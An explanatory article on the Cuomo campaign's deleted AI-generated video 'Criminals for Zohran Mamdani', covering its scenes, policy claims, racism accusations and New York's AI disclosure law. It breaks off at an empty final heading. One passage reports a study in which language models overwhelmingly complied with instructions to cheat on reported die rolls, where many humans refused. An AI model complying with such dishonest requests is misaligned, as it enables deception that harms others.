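# Andrew Cuomo's deleted AI-generated video "Criminals for Zohran Mamdani"

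## What the video showed and how it came to be posted and deleted

"Criminals for Zohran Mamdani" is a two-minute AI-generated campaign video in which fictional criminals endorse Zohran Mamdani for mayor of New York City. The campaign of his rival, Andrew Cuomo, posted it on social media on 22 October 2025, the night of the last debate before the election, and deleted it soon afterwards. Critics called the video racist and Islamophobic. The campaign said a junior staffer had posted an unapproved draft by mistake. Copies kept circulating, and New Yorkers were still arguing about AI in campaign advertising a year later.

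### The mayoral race

Cuomo was governor of New York from 2011 until 2021, when he resigned over accusations of sexual harassment, which he denies. In early June 2025 he was the favorite for the Democratic nomination for mayor. Mamdani, a state assemblymember from Queens and a democratic socialist, beat him 56.4% to 43.6% in the final ranked-choice round of the 24 June primary. Cuomo re-entered the race in July as an independent. The sitting mayor, Eric Adams, was also running as an independent but withdrew in late September, so the last debate had three candidates: Mamdani, Cuomo and the Republican Curtis Sliwa, founder of the Guardian Angels patrol group.

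Cuomo campaigned largely on crime and on fighting antisemitism, and he was losing. Mamdani led him by more than 10 points in September, according to MindSite News' *Mamdani's Plans for Mental Health Crises Aim to End a Cycle* (2025), and still led by double digits on the morning after the last debate, according to Bloomberg's *Cuomo, Mamdani Trade Jabs in Heated Final NYC Mayoral Debate* (2025). Early voting opened three days after the video was posted.

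On 4 November Mamdani won with 50.78% of the vote to Cuomo's 41.32% and Sliwa's 7.01%. Nobody appears to have measured how the video affected the vote, and its effect is hard to infer from the result. Cuomo finished about nine and a half points behind, a little closer than the polls had suggested, but Adams had endorsed him in the days after the video, and President Donald Trump had endorsed him on the eve of the election.

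### AI in Cuomo's campaign before and after the video

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video from a written or visual prompt. A video generator is trained on a very large number of clips to reproduce how described scenes tend to look and move. The user types a description and gets back a few seconds of footage, and an editor joins these clips together with voices and captions. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. The Mamdani in the video is a deepfake, but the criminals who endorse him are not, because they don't depict anyone in particular.

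Cuomo first ran into trouble over AI in the spring of 2025, when his campaign published a 29-page housing plan with a footnote citing a news article whose web address contained the word "ChatGPT". City & State's *2025 is the year New York political campaigns embrace AI* (2025) recounts that the campaign admitted using ChatGPT for research but denied that the chatbot had written any of the plan. Opponents attacked him over it for a news cycle.

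At the start of October, Cuomo's campaign released its first ad of the general election, which used AI to show him driving a subway train, trading stocks and washing skyscraper windows. The real Cuomo also appeared, saying that there were many jobs he could not do but that he was ready to be mayor. Semafor's *Andrew Cuomo embraces AI-self in political ad* (2025) noted that the ad did not attack his opponents and had probably cost much less than filming the stunts. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) quoted Mamdani's retort that a fake Cuomo might be better than the real one.

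The campaign then used AI videos to attack Mamdani. One, the "mini de Blasio" ad, likened him to Bill de Blasio, a former mayor and an old enemy of Cuomo's. Another parodied the educational cartoon *Schoolhouse Rock!* and showed a cartoon Mamdani setting fire to money while a phone with the ChatGPT logo says he is unqualified, according to 404 Media's *Andrew Cuomo Uses AI MPREG Schoolhouse Rock Bill to Attack Mamdani*. On 31 October, even after the embarrassment of 22 October, the campaign released a video of a fake Mamdani trick-or-treating for Halloween, with a notice that it was AI-generated. *NYC mayoral candidates make final push ahead of Election Day* (Izaguirre, 2025) called such ads a fixture of Cuomo's campaign. The city-jobs ad had shown a fake Cuomo, with his consent, whereas the attack ads showed a fake version of his opponent.

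Other candidates also used AI-generated videos against Mamdani. Whitney Tilson, a trailing candidate in the Democratic primary, released an AI-made musical about Mamdani's inexperience in June. Adams, before he dropped out, posted "Camp Zohran", which imagined the city as Mamdani's summer camp, with empty grocery stores. A line in the corner of the video identified it as AI-generated, according to the Denver Gazette's *Eric Adams posts AI-generated 'Camp Zohran' video against Mamdani*. Adams's campaign also posted a cartoon of Mamdani and would not tell City & State whether it was made with AI.

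### The scenes

The video opens on Mamdani walking through New York with a set of keys and eating rice with his hands. Criminals who support him then each explain what a Mamdani government would do for criminals like them. At the end, Mamdani lets a crowd of criminals out of a jail cell and the city burns. TheWrap's *Cuomo Attacked for AI-Made Mamdani Ad With 'Racist' Imagery* gives this outline, and other descriptions match it.

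The shoplifter is a Black man who puts on a medical-style mask and a keffiyeh, the Palestinian scarf, before robbing a store. Truthout's *Cuomo Under Fire for Islamophobic Comments as Campaign Deletes Racist AI Ad* (2025) describes the pimp as a Black man with a cane, a fur coat and a purple suit who is trafficking bloodied white women in a van. A heavyset man in a sleeveless undershirt speaks for domestic abusers. The video also shows a drug dealer, a homeless man, a man at a pro-Palestinian protest, and a white woman who stumbles drunk from a crashed car and says there can be no safety without equality. They declare, "I'm a criminal for Zohran Mamdani!", according to Blaze Media's *Cuomo campaign walks back 'criminals' AI ad against Mamdani*.

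Some scenes show newspaper headlines on the screen. A headline about an "E-Z Pass for Criminals" appears over the shoplifter, and a *New York Post* headline about "pro-prostitution policies" appears over the van. According to an opinion column in Washington Square News (2025), New York University's student paper, the article under the *Post* headline reported only that Mamdani agreed with de Blasio's approach. The column is hostile to Cuomo throughout, but it makes a fair point that the headlines present the characters' account of Mamdani's program as fact, even though the characters themselves are meant as a joke.

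### The policy claims

How much of that account was true? More than Mamdani's defenders allowed, in places, though hardly ever in the form the characters give it.

The drug dealer in the video says that Mamdani plans to decriminalize all drugs and will be "a job creator for drug dealers". The New York State Assembly's *A04929 Summary* shows that Mamdani co-sponsored a state bill to end criminal and civil penalties for possessing controlled substances and to set up a task force on treating addiction as a disease. Selling drugs would remain illegal under the bill, though dealers might benefit if their customers no longer feared arrest. A mayor also has no power to pass a state bill.

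The pimp asks who cares if "legalizing prostitution" increases the sex trafficking of women and girls by 70%. Legalization, which sets up a licensed and regulated trade, was not Mamdani's position. City & State's *Where does Zohran Mamdani stand on prostitution?* (2025) reports that he ran for the Assembly in 2020 on decriminalization, which removes the criminal penalties. He also co-sponsored a bill known as Cecilia's Law, which would drop penalties for sex workers, their clients and their managers while keeping the protections for minors and trafficking victims. As a candidate for mayor he was vague, saying that he had never supported legalization and favored de Blasio's approach, under which the police made fewer prostitution arrests. DW's *Fact check* (2025) rated the claim that he would legalize prostitution misleading.

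The word "managers" gives Cuomo's side some support, since Cecilia's Law would benefit a pimp who coerced nobody, though not the man in the video, who has injured women in his van. Cuomo's own record is also less simple than the video implies, because as governor he signed the 2021 repeal of the law against loitering for prostitution.

The origin of the character's 70% figure is unknown. The Cuomo campaign's earlier press release, *Mamdani's Pro-Prostitution Decriminalization Stance Will Set New York Back*, argues at length that legal markets can raise demand, which traffickers then meet, but it does not contain the figure. The best-known research in the area is a 2013 London School of Economics study of 150 countries. It found that countries with legal prostitution tended to have larger inflows of trafficking victims but warned against treating this as a reason for a ban, according to the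 Sex Workers Project's *Nationwide push to liberalize prostitution laws prompts concerns about human trafficking* (2022). The correlation is also disputed. A research note, *Flawed research on the impact of law reform*, argues that influential studies linking legal prostitution to trafficking are seriously flawed in conception and execution. Moreover, the correlation concerns legalization, which Mamdani said he did not want.

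The homeless man in the video, who wants to smoke crack, gives an outdated account of Mamdani's position on supervised drug use. He complains that Mamdani, instead of getting people into mental health facilities, would give them "safe injection sites" and let them sleep in subway cars. At such sites, which the city calls overdose prevention centers, people use drugs supervised by staff who can reverse an overdose. New York has two, both run by the nonprofit OnPoint NYC. Mamdani co-sponsored a bill to establish a program of these centers, listed in LegiPlex's *Zohran Mamdani 2025-2026 Regular Session*. In an October debate, however, he backed only keeping the existing two open, as Crain's *Overdose prevention centers sheltered hundreds* (2026) reports. WNYC's *30 Issues in 30 Days* (2025) described this as a reversal of his longstanding support for more centers, and gave Cuomo's position as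 keeping the existing ones without expanding. By the end of October, then, the two men held much the same view on the centers.

The part of the complaint about the subway contradicts Mamdani's proposal. WNYC reported in *Zohran Mamdani's plan to use empty subway retail space for homeless outreach* (2025) that he planned to turn vacant shops in the stations into drop-in and crisis hubs that could connect people to longer-term care, at an estimated cost of $10 million. The plan might not have worked, but it was meant to get people out of the trains and into care.

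The domestic abuser's line has the longest history. He is pleased that a woman he beats will get a social worker instead of a "pesky cop". In a podcast interview in July 2020, Mamdani named domestic violence among the situations that people with specific training would handle far better than an armed officer. The *New York Post* publicized the interview in July 2025. Malashenko (2026), in the Lead Stories fact check *Mamdani Did NOT Say That 'Husbands Are Allowed To Beat Their Wives'*, found no suggestion in the interview that anyone should ignore such calls, and no plan in the 2025 platform to stop answering them. Mamdani said after the election that the idea had not been among his campaign's proposals.

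Mamdani had proposed a Department of Community Safety, a civilian agency that would send mental health teams to people in crisis and fund programs against gun violence. The April 2025 plan put its budget at $1.1 billion, with $605 million moved from existing offices and $455 million in new money whose sources he had only partly identified, according to the Queens Daily Eagle's *Queens mayoral candidate pitches new Department of Community Safety*. In a September interview with CBS News (2025), he argued that the change would leave officers freer to deal with shootings, murders and other serious crimes. The plan did take police off some calls altogether. Its white paper called for ending the "co-response" teams that pair officers with mental health workers, as City & State (2026) reported. An ad attacking that proposal would have had a sound factual basis, but the video used domestic violence,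 where the evidence was a five-year-old remark. Once in office, Mamdani moved slowly even on mental health. The community safety office he opened in March 2026 had two staff members and few immediate plans to change how the city answers emergency calls, according to the Associated Press' *NYC Mayor Mamdani launches community safety office* (2026).

The remaining scenes are the shoplifter and the opened jail. Cuomo had already raised the shoplifting theme at the first debate, on 16 October, when he pressed Mamdani over a push by the Democratic Socialists of America, to which Mamdani belongs, to scrap misdemeanor charges. He told viewers that Mamdani would not enforce the laws on assault and larceny (Briefly's *Andrew Cuomo hits Zohran Mamdani during NYC mayoral debate* has an extract). This attributes an organization's demand to one of its members. The jail scene has even less basis. The closest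 match in the agenda that Gov1's *What NYC Mayor-elect Zohran Mamdani's public safety agenda could mean for NYPD* (2025) outlines is the city's plan to close the Rikers Island jail complex, which is different from releasing its inmates. Police staffing would stay flat under the same agenda.

### Posting, deletion and re-upload

Sources agree on the date the video was posted but not on the time. PoliticsNY's *Cuomo faces backlash after campaign releases, then deletes* and The Guardian both say it went up about 20 minutes after the debate started. Blaze Media, citing The New York Times, says it was posted just as the debate was ending, while Truthout says it appeared before the debate began. The 20-minute account is the most likely because it is the most precise and two outlets report it, but the conflict is unresolved. On any of these timings, the campaign posted its attack on Mamdani around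 the time Cuomo was debating him.

How long the video stayed online is also unclear. Cuomo's spokesman, Rich Azzopardi, said the campaign took it down after five minutes, but the campaign had good reason to prefer a short figure. TMJ News' *'Despicable': Rights Group Condemn Cuomo's 9/11 Remarks and Racist AI Attack* says only that it came down "within hours". The advertising blogger Dabitch writes in *Political attack ads have reached new levels of AI absurd* that it went viral within 20 minutes and then vanished. Most reports say only that it was removed "quickly", which could mean five minutes or half an hour.

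Either way, the post stayed up long enough for someone to save it. Prem Thakker, a reporter at the news site Zeteo, uploaded the video again. Blaze Media reported that one post containing the video passed 2.5 million views, but did not say whether it was Thakker's. People who hated the video shared it, as did admirers on the right, one of whom called it the most honest political ad of the season. The copy on Dabitch's blog runs two minutes and 13 seconds.

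No outlet appears to have reported who wrote the script, who assembled the scenes or which tool generated them. In its statement, the campaign blamed an unnamed junior employee for posting the video but did not explain how it was made. The likeness of Mamdani does not identify the tool either. In tests of image and video generators that Columbia Journalism Review published two weeks earlier, ChatGPT produced pictures of every candidate in the race, while Grok and Meta AI drew Mamdani but got his face wrong.

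## The accusation of racism and the campaign's explanation

Critics began calling the video racist the night the campaign posted it. Antonia Hylton, an MSNBC host, wrote on X that it was sad "and pretty racist". TheWrap reported that Shannon Watts, co-founder of the gun-control group Moms Demand Action, called it "so gross and full of racist stereotypes" and singled out the Black pimp with his van of white women. The journalist Laila Al-Arian also criticized it. Bill de Blasio called it "disqualifying" and wrote that no candidate who "approves a racist, disgusting ad like this" should govern (Marcus, 2025, *NYC mayoral frontrunner Mamdani condemns 'racist' attacks from Cuomo after 9/11 comments*). De Blasio, an old enemy of Cuomo, assumed that Cuomo had approved the video, which the campaign denied.

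The most detailed complaint came the next day from CAIR Action (2025), a Muslim political organization, which went through the video image by image.

### The three disputed images

The critics mostly asserted their case in a sentence or two, but the argument behind it is easy to reconstruct. An ad about crime needs to show criminals and what they would gain from Mamdani's policies. Some details in the video serve neither purpose, and the critics claim that its makers included them because they play on a prejudice.

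The rice is the clearest case, because eating with one's hands has nothing to do with crime. CAIR Action called the image a degrading stereotype long used to mark Muslims and immigrants as outsiders. Earlier in 2025, a right-wing X account had posted a clip of Mamdani eating biryani with his hands while answering questions about his campaign. Brandon Gill, a Republican congressman from Texas, responded that "civilized people in America don't eat like this" and that those who refused to adopt Western customs should go back to the Third World. *Islamophobia and the Political Rise of Zohran Mamdani* (Tazamal, 2026), a report for Georgetown University's Bridge Initiative, argues that the video likewise tried to frame Mamdani as culturally inferior. It is unknown whether the video's makers had Gill's comment in mind, but many people who had followed the race would have thought of it.

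The shoplifter's keffiyeh links a thief to the Palestinian cause. The student columnist in Washington Square News read it as a disguise, but the man is already wearing a medical-style mask, so the scarf does little to hide him. Mamdani's support for Palestinians was a major issue in the election, but it had no bearing on shoplifting. The video also includes a man at a pro-Palestinian protest among its criminals.

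Basim Elkarra, CAIR Action's director, said the video depicted "Muslims and Black New Yorkers as criminals and predators". That is accurate for the shoplifter and the pimp, who are Black. His claim about Muslims goes a little too far, since no published description of the video identifies any of the criminals as Muslim, and many people who wear keffiyehs are not Muslim.

Critics objected to the video's depiction of the pimp as a Black man in a fur coat and purple suit with injured white women in his power. The idea that Black men prey on white women has a long history in the United States, where lynch mobs used it as a pretext for murder. Mamdani's record on prostitution was a fair subject, and a pimp belongs in an ad about prostitution policy, but the attack would have worked just as well with a different pimp and different victims.

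### The defense

Many viewers on the right liked the video. Blaze Media, which described the ad as satire, reported that one viewer wrote "Truth in advertising" and another called it the only good thing ever to come from Cuomo. On this view, the video is a joke about leniency, and each criminal stands for a policy. The cast also isn't all Black, since the drunk driver who wants equality before safety is a white woman.

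This defense is a reasonable reply to the charge that the video equates crime with Black people. It also applies to the drunk driver, the drug dealer, the homeless man and the domestic abuser, whose lines all concern public safety. CAIR Action listed the abuser among the "racist caricatures" without explaining what was racist about him. The defense does not explain the keffiyeh, the styling of the pimp and his victims, or the rice, which relates to no policy, and adding a white drunk driver changes none of these.

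One defender, Dabitch, did address the rice, pointing out that Mamdani had himself released photos in which he eats with his hands. So the video did not invent the habit, and caricaturists always exaggerate real traits. But showing voters how you eat is different from using an opponent's way of eating to open a video about criminals. Dabitch also wrote that the video "leans so hard into the stereotypes that it's hilarious", which agrees with critics that it uses stereotypes and disputes only whether anyone should mind. Satire can use a stereotype to mock the people who believe it, but this video mocks Mamdani and his supporters.

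The accusation is therefore strong for three images and weak for most of the others. Cuomo's campaign did not contest it. In the statements the press quoted, his spokesman did not defend the images as satire or apologize for them.

### What the campaign denied and what it conceded

Rich Azzopardi, Andrew Cuomo's spokesman, told The New York Times that somebody had posted the video "in error" when it "wasn't done yet". In a longer statement, which Truthout traces to the news site amNewYork, he called it "a draft proposal that was neither finished nor approved". He added that it had skipped the normal legal process and that a junior staffer had posted it inadvertently, "which is why it was taken down five minutes later".

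Azzopardi denied that anyone senior had approved the video and that the campaign had meant to publish it. He did not deny that it was the campaign's own work, and a "draft proposal" is something that people inside a campaign, or working for it, have made for others to consider. He did not say that anyone had objected to the images before the video was posted, or that the campaign would have rejected the finished version. He said the campaign deleted the video because it was an unapproved draft, and he said nothing about whether it was offensive.

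The columnist in Washington Square News objected that the video "was clearly far enough along to be released", and that blaming a junior staffer did not excuse the team that wrote and generated it. The columnist is right about responsibility, but the video's finished look is less convincing as evidence that the campaign meant to post it. A polished two-minute filmed ad requires paying for actors, locations and a crew, and a campaign seldom spends that much on an idea it may drop. A video generator produces polished footage on the first day, so an AI-made draft can look finished before anyone senior has seen it. Still, someone had written lines for at least half a dozen characters and matched newspaper headlines to the scenes, which is good evidence of deliberate work on the content, whether or not the campaign planned to release it.

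The timing is consistent with either a deliberate or an accidental posting. A campaign would want to release a prepared attack on a debate night, but senior staff are also busy then, and a junior employee might post the wrong file. How long the video stayed up is uncertain. Deletion within five minutes would suggest that the campaign caught its own mistake, while a longer delay would look more like a response to the backlash. On balance, an accidental posting is plausible, but it would not explain why the campaign made the video.

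Cuomo does not appear to have addressed the video himself. At a news conference with Muslim leaders in Queens two days later, he defended his conduct on a radio show and accused Mamdani of "playing the victim", according to amNewYork's *NYC Mayor's Race* (2025), but the article has no comment from him on the video. *Zohran Mamdani chokes back tears in emotional speech defending Muslim identity* (Offenhartz, 2025) likewise quotes Cuomo about the radio show but only a spokesperson about the video. The video did not come up in PBS's half-hour television interview *Andrew Cuomo* (2025), broadcast the same day, although the host asked him whether he had done enough to reach out to Muslims. On the eve of the election, Izaguirre still reported only the spokesperson's statement that the video had been posted in error.

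### The darkened beard

Cuomo's side had offered a similar excuse four months earlier. In June 2025, Jacob Kornbluh, a reporter at The Forward, posted a digital copy of a mailer aimed at Jewish voters. It said that Mamdani "rejects Jewish rights" and showed a photo of him altered to make his beard darker and thicker. The mailer came from Fix the City, a super PAC, which may raise unlimited sums for political spending but may not coordinate with a candidate. Steven M. Cohen, a lawyer who had advised Cuomo for more than a decade, founded the group, which had raised $13 million, according to Gothamist's *Zohran Mamdani accuses pro-Cuomo super PAC of racism for altering his image* (2025).

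Mamdani called the picture "blatant Islamophobia" and said that the change was meant to make him look threatening. Fix the City replied that a vendor had proposed the mailer, that the group had rejected it on review and had it corrected, and that someone had put it online without the group's consent. The group probably did not send the mailer, although Tazamal writes that it did. Fix the City denied sending it, and Mamdani's spokesman told Gothamist that his campaign had not obtained a physical copy.

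In both cases, Cuomo's allies said that an unapproved draft had become public and blamed someone in a minor role. Fix the City had the better excuse, because it had not published the mailer itself and said it had reviewed and rejected the image. The Cuomo campaign posted the video from its own account and never said that anyone had rejected it.

Commenting on the mailer, Azzopardi said that any attempt to alter another person's appearance in a campaign's materials was "absurd and disrespectful", and added "period". That comment is awkward in retrospect because by October he was speaking for a campaign that had made several AI videos of a fake Mamdani.

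Gothamist also noted that Cuomo's 2018 campaign for governor printed a flier with false claims suggesting that his rival Cynthia Nixon was antisemitic. The campaign said that a former top aide had signed off on the flier. Cuomo called it a mistake but said he had known nothing about its production. Because a senior figure had approved the flier, it is hard to assume that a normal approval process would have stopped the 2025 video. The earlier case does not prove that the campaign's 2025 explanation was false, since campaigns produce a lot of material and do make mistakes.

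### The Rosenberg interview

The morning after the video appeared, Cuomo argued in an interview with Sid Rosenberg, a conservative host on the New York radio station WABC, that a mayor must be ready for a crisis on any day. "God forbid, another 9/11," he said, and asked whether Rosenberg could imagine Mamdani in charge. Rosenberg answered that Mamdani would be cheering. Cuomo laughed and said, "That's another problem."

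Governor Kathy Hochul told Cuomo to "get out of the gutter". Representative Jerry Nadler, who had endorsed Mamdani, accused Cuomo of stoking hatred, as did some people far from Mamdani politically. Representative Ritchie Torres, one of Israel's strongest supporters in Congress, called the insinuation "beyond disgusting".

Cuomo gave more than one account of what he had meant. At first he said that the "problem" was Mamdani's association with Hasan Piker, a streamer who once said that America deserved the 9/11 attacks. City & State's *Cuomo under fire after apparent Islamophobic comment* (2025) pointed out that Piker had not come up before the exchange, though Azzopardi insisted that he was on Cuomo's mind. A day later Cuomo said that he hadn't taken Rosenberg's remark seriously at the time, that it was offensive, and that it "did not come out of my mouth". The remark was indeed Rosenberg's,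 and he claimed it as his own, refused to apologize and told critics to leave Cuomo out of it, according to Barrett Media's *Sid Rosenberg*. Cuomo also made the argument in his opening question during the PBS interview, with Hurricane Sandy and COVID as further examples. His reply to Rosenberg is harder to defend, because it sounds like agreement.

The interview changed how people understood the video. Defenders could present the video on its own as a rough joke about crime, but within a day it was one of two incidents, the other involving a Muslim candidate and terrorism. CAIR Action condemned both in one statement and reversed their order, writing that the campaign had "escalated" from the radio remarks to the video. Adams strengthened the association when he endorsed Cuomo that afternoon and, with Cuomo beside him, warned about "Islamic extremism" in Europe. The interview is weak evidence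 about the video itself, because it came later and doesn't show what the people who made the video intended.

Because of this overlap, Mamdani's comments about the radio interview were often mistaken for comments about the ad. Fox News reported that he had called the ad "just disgusting" on social media, but he posted those words in response to the interview, as both TheWrap and Mediaite's *Zohran Mamdani Reacts to Cuomo Radio Interview* reported. He also said "This is disgusting" on the television station WPIX that day, and the station's own story, carried by NewsNation, shows he was again referring to the radio remarks. De Blasio was the one who called the video disgusting.

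Mamdani came closer to addressing the video on 24 October, in a speech outside a Bronx mosque. He said he would not change "how I eat" and complained about ads that "mock the way I eat", but he attributed those ads to super PACs and did not mention the video.

### Does AI push ads toward bigotry?

Alex Bores, a Democratic state assemblymember from Manhattan who has sponsored AI legislation, suggested two reasons why AI-made political ads might turn out bigoted. One is that the generators learned from material full of stereotypes and reproduce them. The other is that there is no actor who might object to the role.

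There is good evidence that video generators reproduce stereotypes. Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026), in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, made 3,660 short videos with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and measured how similar they were using an image-recognition model called CLIP. They scored each video of a person by its average similarity to a set of pleasant videos minus its average similarity to a set of unpleasant ones. Videos of white people scored on average 1.13 standard deviations higher than videos of Black people, and the gap among men alone was 1.41. By convention, a gap above 0.8 is large. There was no significant difference between white and Black women.

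Some of the gap may come from CLIP, which has its own biases. Sun and colleagues also requested only a face on a gray background and did not test criminal roles. But they found that Sora's pictures of 17 occupations closely followed the racial makeup of the real workforce. When they added an instruction to avoid bias, Sora associated janitors and postal workers with Black people even more. So it is quite believable that someone typed "pimp" and got a Black man in a purple suit.

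That could explain at most one of the three disputed images, the pimp scene, and someone still had to watch that scene and keep it. A generator is unlikely to put a keffiyeh on a shoplifter or rice in Mamdani's hands unless someone asks for it.

The evidence about the missing actor is more indirect. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which people could earn more by misreporting die rolls. In one of them, 390 participants wrote instructions for a human or a language model that would report the rolls for them. When the instructions called for outright cheating, about half of the human agents refused, even though they lost money by refusing. The models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, overwhelmingly complied. Participants did not ask the models for significantly more cheating than they asked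 of the humans.

This fits Bores's suggestion well. On this evidence, AI need not make a campaign's staff more willing to request something ugly, because it removes the people who might have refused. But misreporting dice rolls for a few cents is very different from playing a racist caricature, and actors have often accepted degrading parts. Needing real people on camera did not stop MGM and the publisher William Randolph Hearst from producing attack films against Upton Sinclair, the socialist writer who ran for governor of California in 1934. The films, discussed in the Washington Square News column, passed for real interviews with voters and showed Sinclair's supporters as communists and freeloading hobos.

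## Whether New York law required an AI label

Common Cause New York, a government watchdog group, called the video "offensive and a shocking attempt at fear-mongering" and told The New York Times that the campaign might have broken state election law by not disclosing its use of AI, Truthout reported. It was unclear whether the campaign had broken the law. No court had tested it, and the campaign could plausibly have argued that nobody would mistake the video for reality or that it was satire, though it made neither argument.

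### What the law requires

In early 2024, an audio clip circulated in New York City in which a party chairman seemed to curse and disparage a sitting member of Congress. The clip was AI-generated, according to *NY Law Amended to Restrict AI Deceptive Practices in Elections*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. That April, the legislature used the state budget to amend section 14-106 of the Election Law, which governs political communications.

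The amendment created a category called materially deceptive media. Under the official text, the New York State Senate's *Political communication*, an image, video or recording belongs to it only if three things are true:

- It looks or sounds so convincing that a reasonable person could not tell it from reality.
- It depicts something that did not happen, or significantly changes how it happened.
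- Someone made or altered it with AI, other software or some other technological means.

Anyone who publishes a political communication that includes such media, and has "actual knowledge that it is materially deceptive", must disclose the fact. The notice on a video must read "This video has been manipulated". It must be easy for the average viewer to read and no smaller than the other text on the screen. The law does not set how long the notice must stay on screen. The notice does not have to mention AI, and a tag such as "Made with AI" does not match the required wording.

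The law exempts satire and parody from the labeling requirement. It also exempts news organizations that acknowledge doubts about the material's authenticity, and broadcasters that have told ad buyers about equivalent disclosure rules. Platforms are exempt when someone else supplied the content, so the duty to label Cuomo's video fell on his campaign and not on X.

The "actual knowledge" condition was a late change. The April version covered anyone who "knows or should know" that the media is deceptive. In May, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the election law* (2024), which narrowed this to actual knowledge. Broadcasters welcomed the change because it reduced their risk of being drawn into candidates' lawsuits, and the New York State Broadcasters Association's *Governor Hochul Signs New "Deceptive" Political AI Legislation* called it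 a win for the industry. The new standard also applied to campaigns, which know far better than television stations how their ads were made. The standard was still in force when Cuomo's campaign posted the video. A bill from March 2026, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the election law* (2026), restates the disclosure rules and lists no later amendment to them.

### Did the video carry a label?

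Sources disagree about whether the video was labeled as AI-generated. In November 2025, The Guardian described it as unlabeled. The student columnist in Washington Square News also wrote that the campaign had not disclosed its use of AI, and Common Cause's complaint makes sense only if that is true. But Cole (2026) wrote in *The Republican Nominee for New York Governor Made a Creepy, AI-Generated Video*, published by 404 Media, that the video "was labeled as AI."

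The video was probably unlabeled. TheWrap, Truthout and Blaze Media all describe its scenes in some detail and none mentions a notice, though reporters might not bother to mention one. The campaign's response is better evidence, because it could easily have answered Common Cause by pointing to a label if there had been one. Cuomo's spokesman instead said that the draft had skipped the normal legal process, which would presumably have included a check for the notice. Cole mentions a label but does not say where it was or what it said, and was writing more than ten months later in an article about another candidate. Cole may have been thinking of another Cuomo ad, since the city-jobs and Halloween ads both had notices, or of a tag that somebody added to a copy, but neither explanation is confirmed.

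Even if Cole is right, the campaign may not have complied, because the law prescribes a specific sentence, and a label identifying the video as AI-generated is not that sentence. The video also shows newspaper headlines on the screen. Read literally, the size rule would have required a notice at least as large as those headlines.

### Was it materially deceptive?

The law does not define "political communication", but an attack on an opponent, posted from a candidate's own account during the last debate, is a very clear example. Greenberg Traurig's lawyers wrote that people generally understand the term to include digital advertisements. Cuomo's campaign could have argued that an ordinary social media post is not an advertisement because nobody pays to place it. But the disclosure rule for deceptive media does not depend on spending, although parts of section 14-106 do, such as the rule that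 a committee must put "Paid for by" on communications it has spent money on.

The video also clearly depicts things that did not happen, and the campaign clearly made it with AI. The criminals are invented, but the definition covers any "representation of speech or conduct" and does not require the speaker to be a real person. A convincing interview with an invented voter could therefore qualify, as the fake interviews in the 1934 films against Upton Sinclair presumably would have if made with today's software.

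Mamdani appears in the video as a deepfake. TheWrap and Truthout describe his actions but mention no spoken lines, so, judging by their descriptions, the video misrepresents his conduct but not his speech. The criminals make most of the video's misstatements about his policies. The law concerns fabricated scenes and has little bearing on those misstatements, just as a campaign may misdescribe an opponent's platform in a leaflet without adding a notice.

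The hard question is whether a reasonable person could have taken the video for reality. The legal test is whether the media is "visually or audibly" indistinguishable from reality, which suggests that the look and sound of the footage matter, rather than whether the events are believable. Most of the video would fail a test of believability, since nobody would think that a candidate for mayor had let a crowd out of jail while the city burned, or that a pimp had recorded an endorsement.

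On that reading, the opening matters most. A politician walking down a street and eating rice is an ordinary sight, and Mamdani really had eaten with his hands on camera. The best argument for Common Cause's position is that one convincing scene could be enough to require a notice on the whole video, because the duty applies to any communication that "includes" materially deceptive media.

A judge could have ruled either way on whether the footage was convincing. Two weeks before the video, Columbia Journalism Review had written that the glossy images in Cuomo's city-jobs ad were "immediately recognizable as AI to anyone who spends time on online platforms today", but many reasonable people don't spend much time there. A Washington Square News columnist worried about older voters in particular, citing AARP surveys in which eight out of 10 undecided voters were over 50. Still, the campaign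 posted the video on social media, where viewers were more likely than most people to recognize the style.

### Does a mistake count?

The campaign's explanation that a junior staffer had posted a draft in error does not work very well as a denial of knowledge under the law. The knowledge requirement is about whether the publisher knew the media was deceptive, and posting the video by mistake does not change what the campaign knew about it. The law has no exception for drafts or for posts that are deleted quickly.

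The campaign could have tried two other arguments. The first is that it did not publish the video, because an employee acted without permission. That might work if a stranger had broken into the account, but it is much weaker if the campaign had trusted the employee with access. The second is that the staffer may not have known what was in the post, if they had meant to upload a different file. A court would then have to decide whether to count the knowledge of colleagues who had made the video.

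The other argument is that "actual knowledge that it is materially deceptive" means more than knowing that a video is AI-generated. The definition of "materially deceptive" includes realism, so a campaign that thought everyone would recognize its video as AI could say it never knew the video was deceptive in the legal sense. The wording allows this reading, though it would make the law very hard to enforce against anyone who claimed to be joking.

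### Would the satire exemption have applied?

The law does not define satire either, but much of the video works as satire. A drug dealer praising a politician as a job creator is an old kind of joke, in which praise from a disreputable speaker serves as an insult. Being unfair or racist does not stop the joke from being satire.

The campaign never invoked the exemption in the statements that the press quoted. It could still have done so in court, since the exemption depends on what the media is and not on what its publisher said at the time. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor in 2026, did invoke it for his AI videos. Commenting on one of them in City & State's *Hochul said what???* (2026), the election lawyer Sarah Steiner said that a campaign cannot simply label something controversial as parody. She argued that if viewers have to be very discerning to see that something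 isn't real, it is misleading whatever anyone calls it.

Most of Cuomo's video is exempt by Steiner's standard, because it takes no discernment to see that the cheering criminals are a rhetorical device. The rice scene is harder to defend, since it contains no sign that it is a joke. The law does not specify whether a court should judge an ad as a whole or scene by scene. The video as a whole probably qualifies for the exemption, and this would have been the campaign's best defense. But the campaign would have had to claim the images as a deliberate joke after telling reporters that nobody had approved them.

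### The label on the city-jobs ad

Three weeks earlier, a campaign ad in which a fake Cuomo drives a subway train and washes windows did carry an on-screen notice that it was created with AI. Gonzalez questioned whether the notice was large and legible enough to comply with the law, according to Particle.news' *AI Becomes a Campaign Staple in New York*, which adds that the ad might be exempt as self-parody.

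Gonzalez sponsored the 2024 bill and knew the rule well. Whatever its size, the notice apparently did not use the sentence that the law prescribes. But the rule probably did not apply. The ad's joke was that Cuomo could not do these jobs, and the real Cuomo said so in it, so few viewers probably thought that he actually drove trains.

The ad shows that the campaign knew about labeling by the start of October, so ignorance of the practice cannot explain why the later video apparently had no notice. The notice could have been missing because the video was a draft that had skipped legal review.

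### Who could have enforced the law

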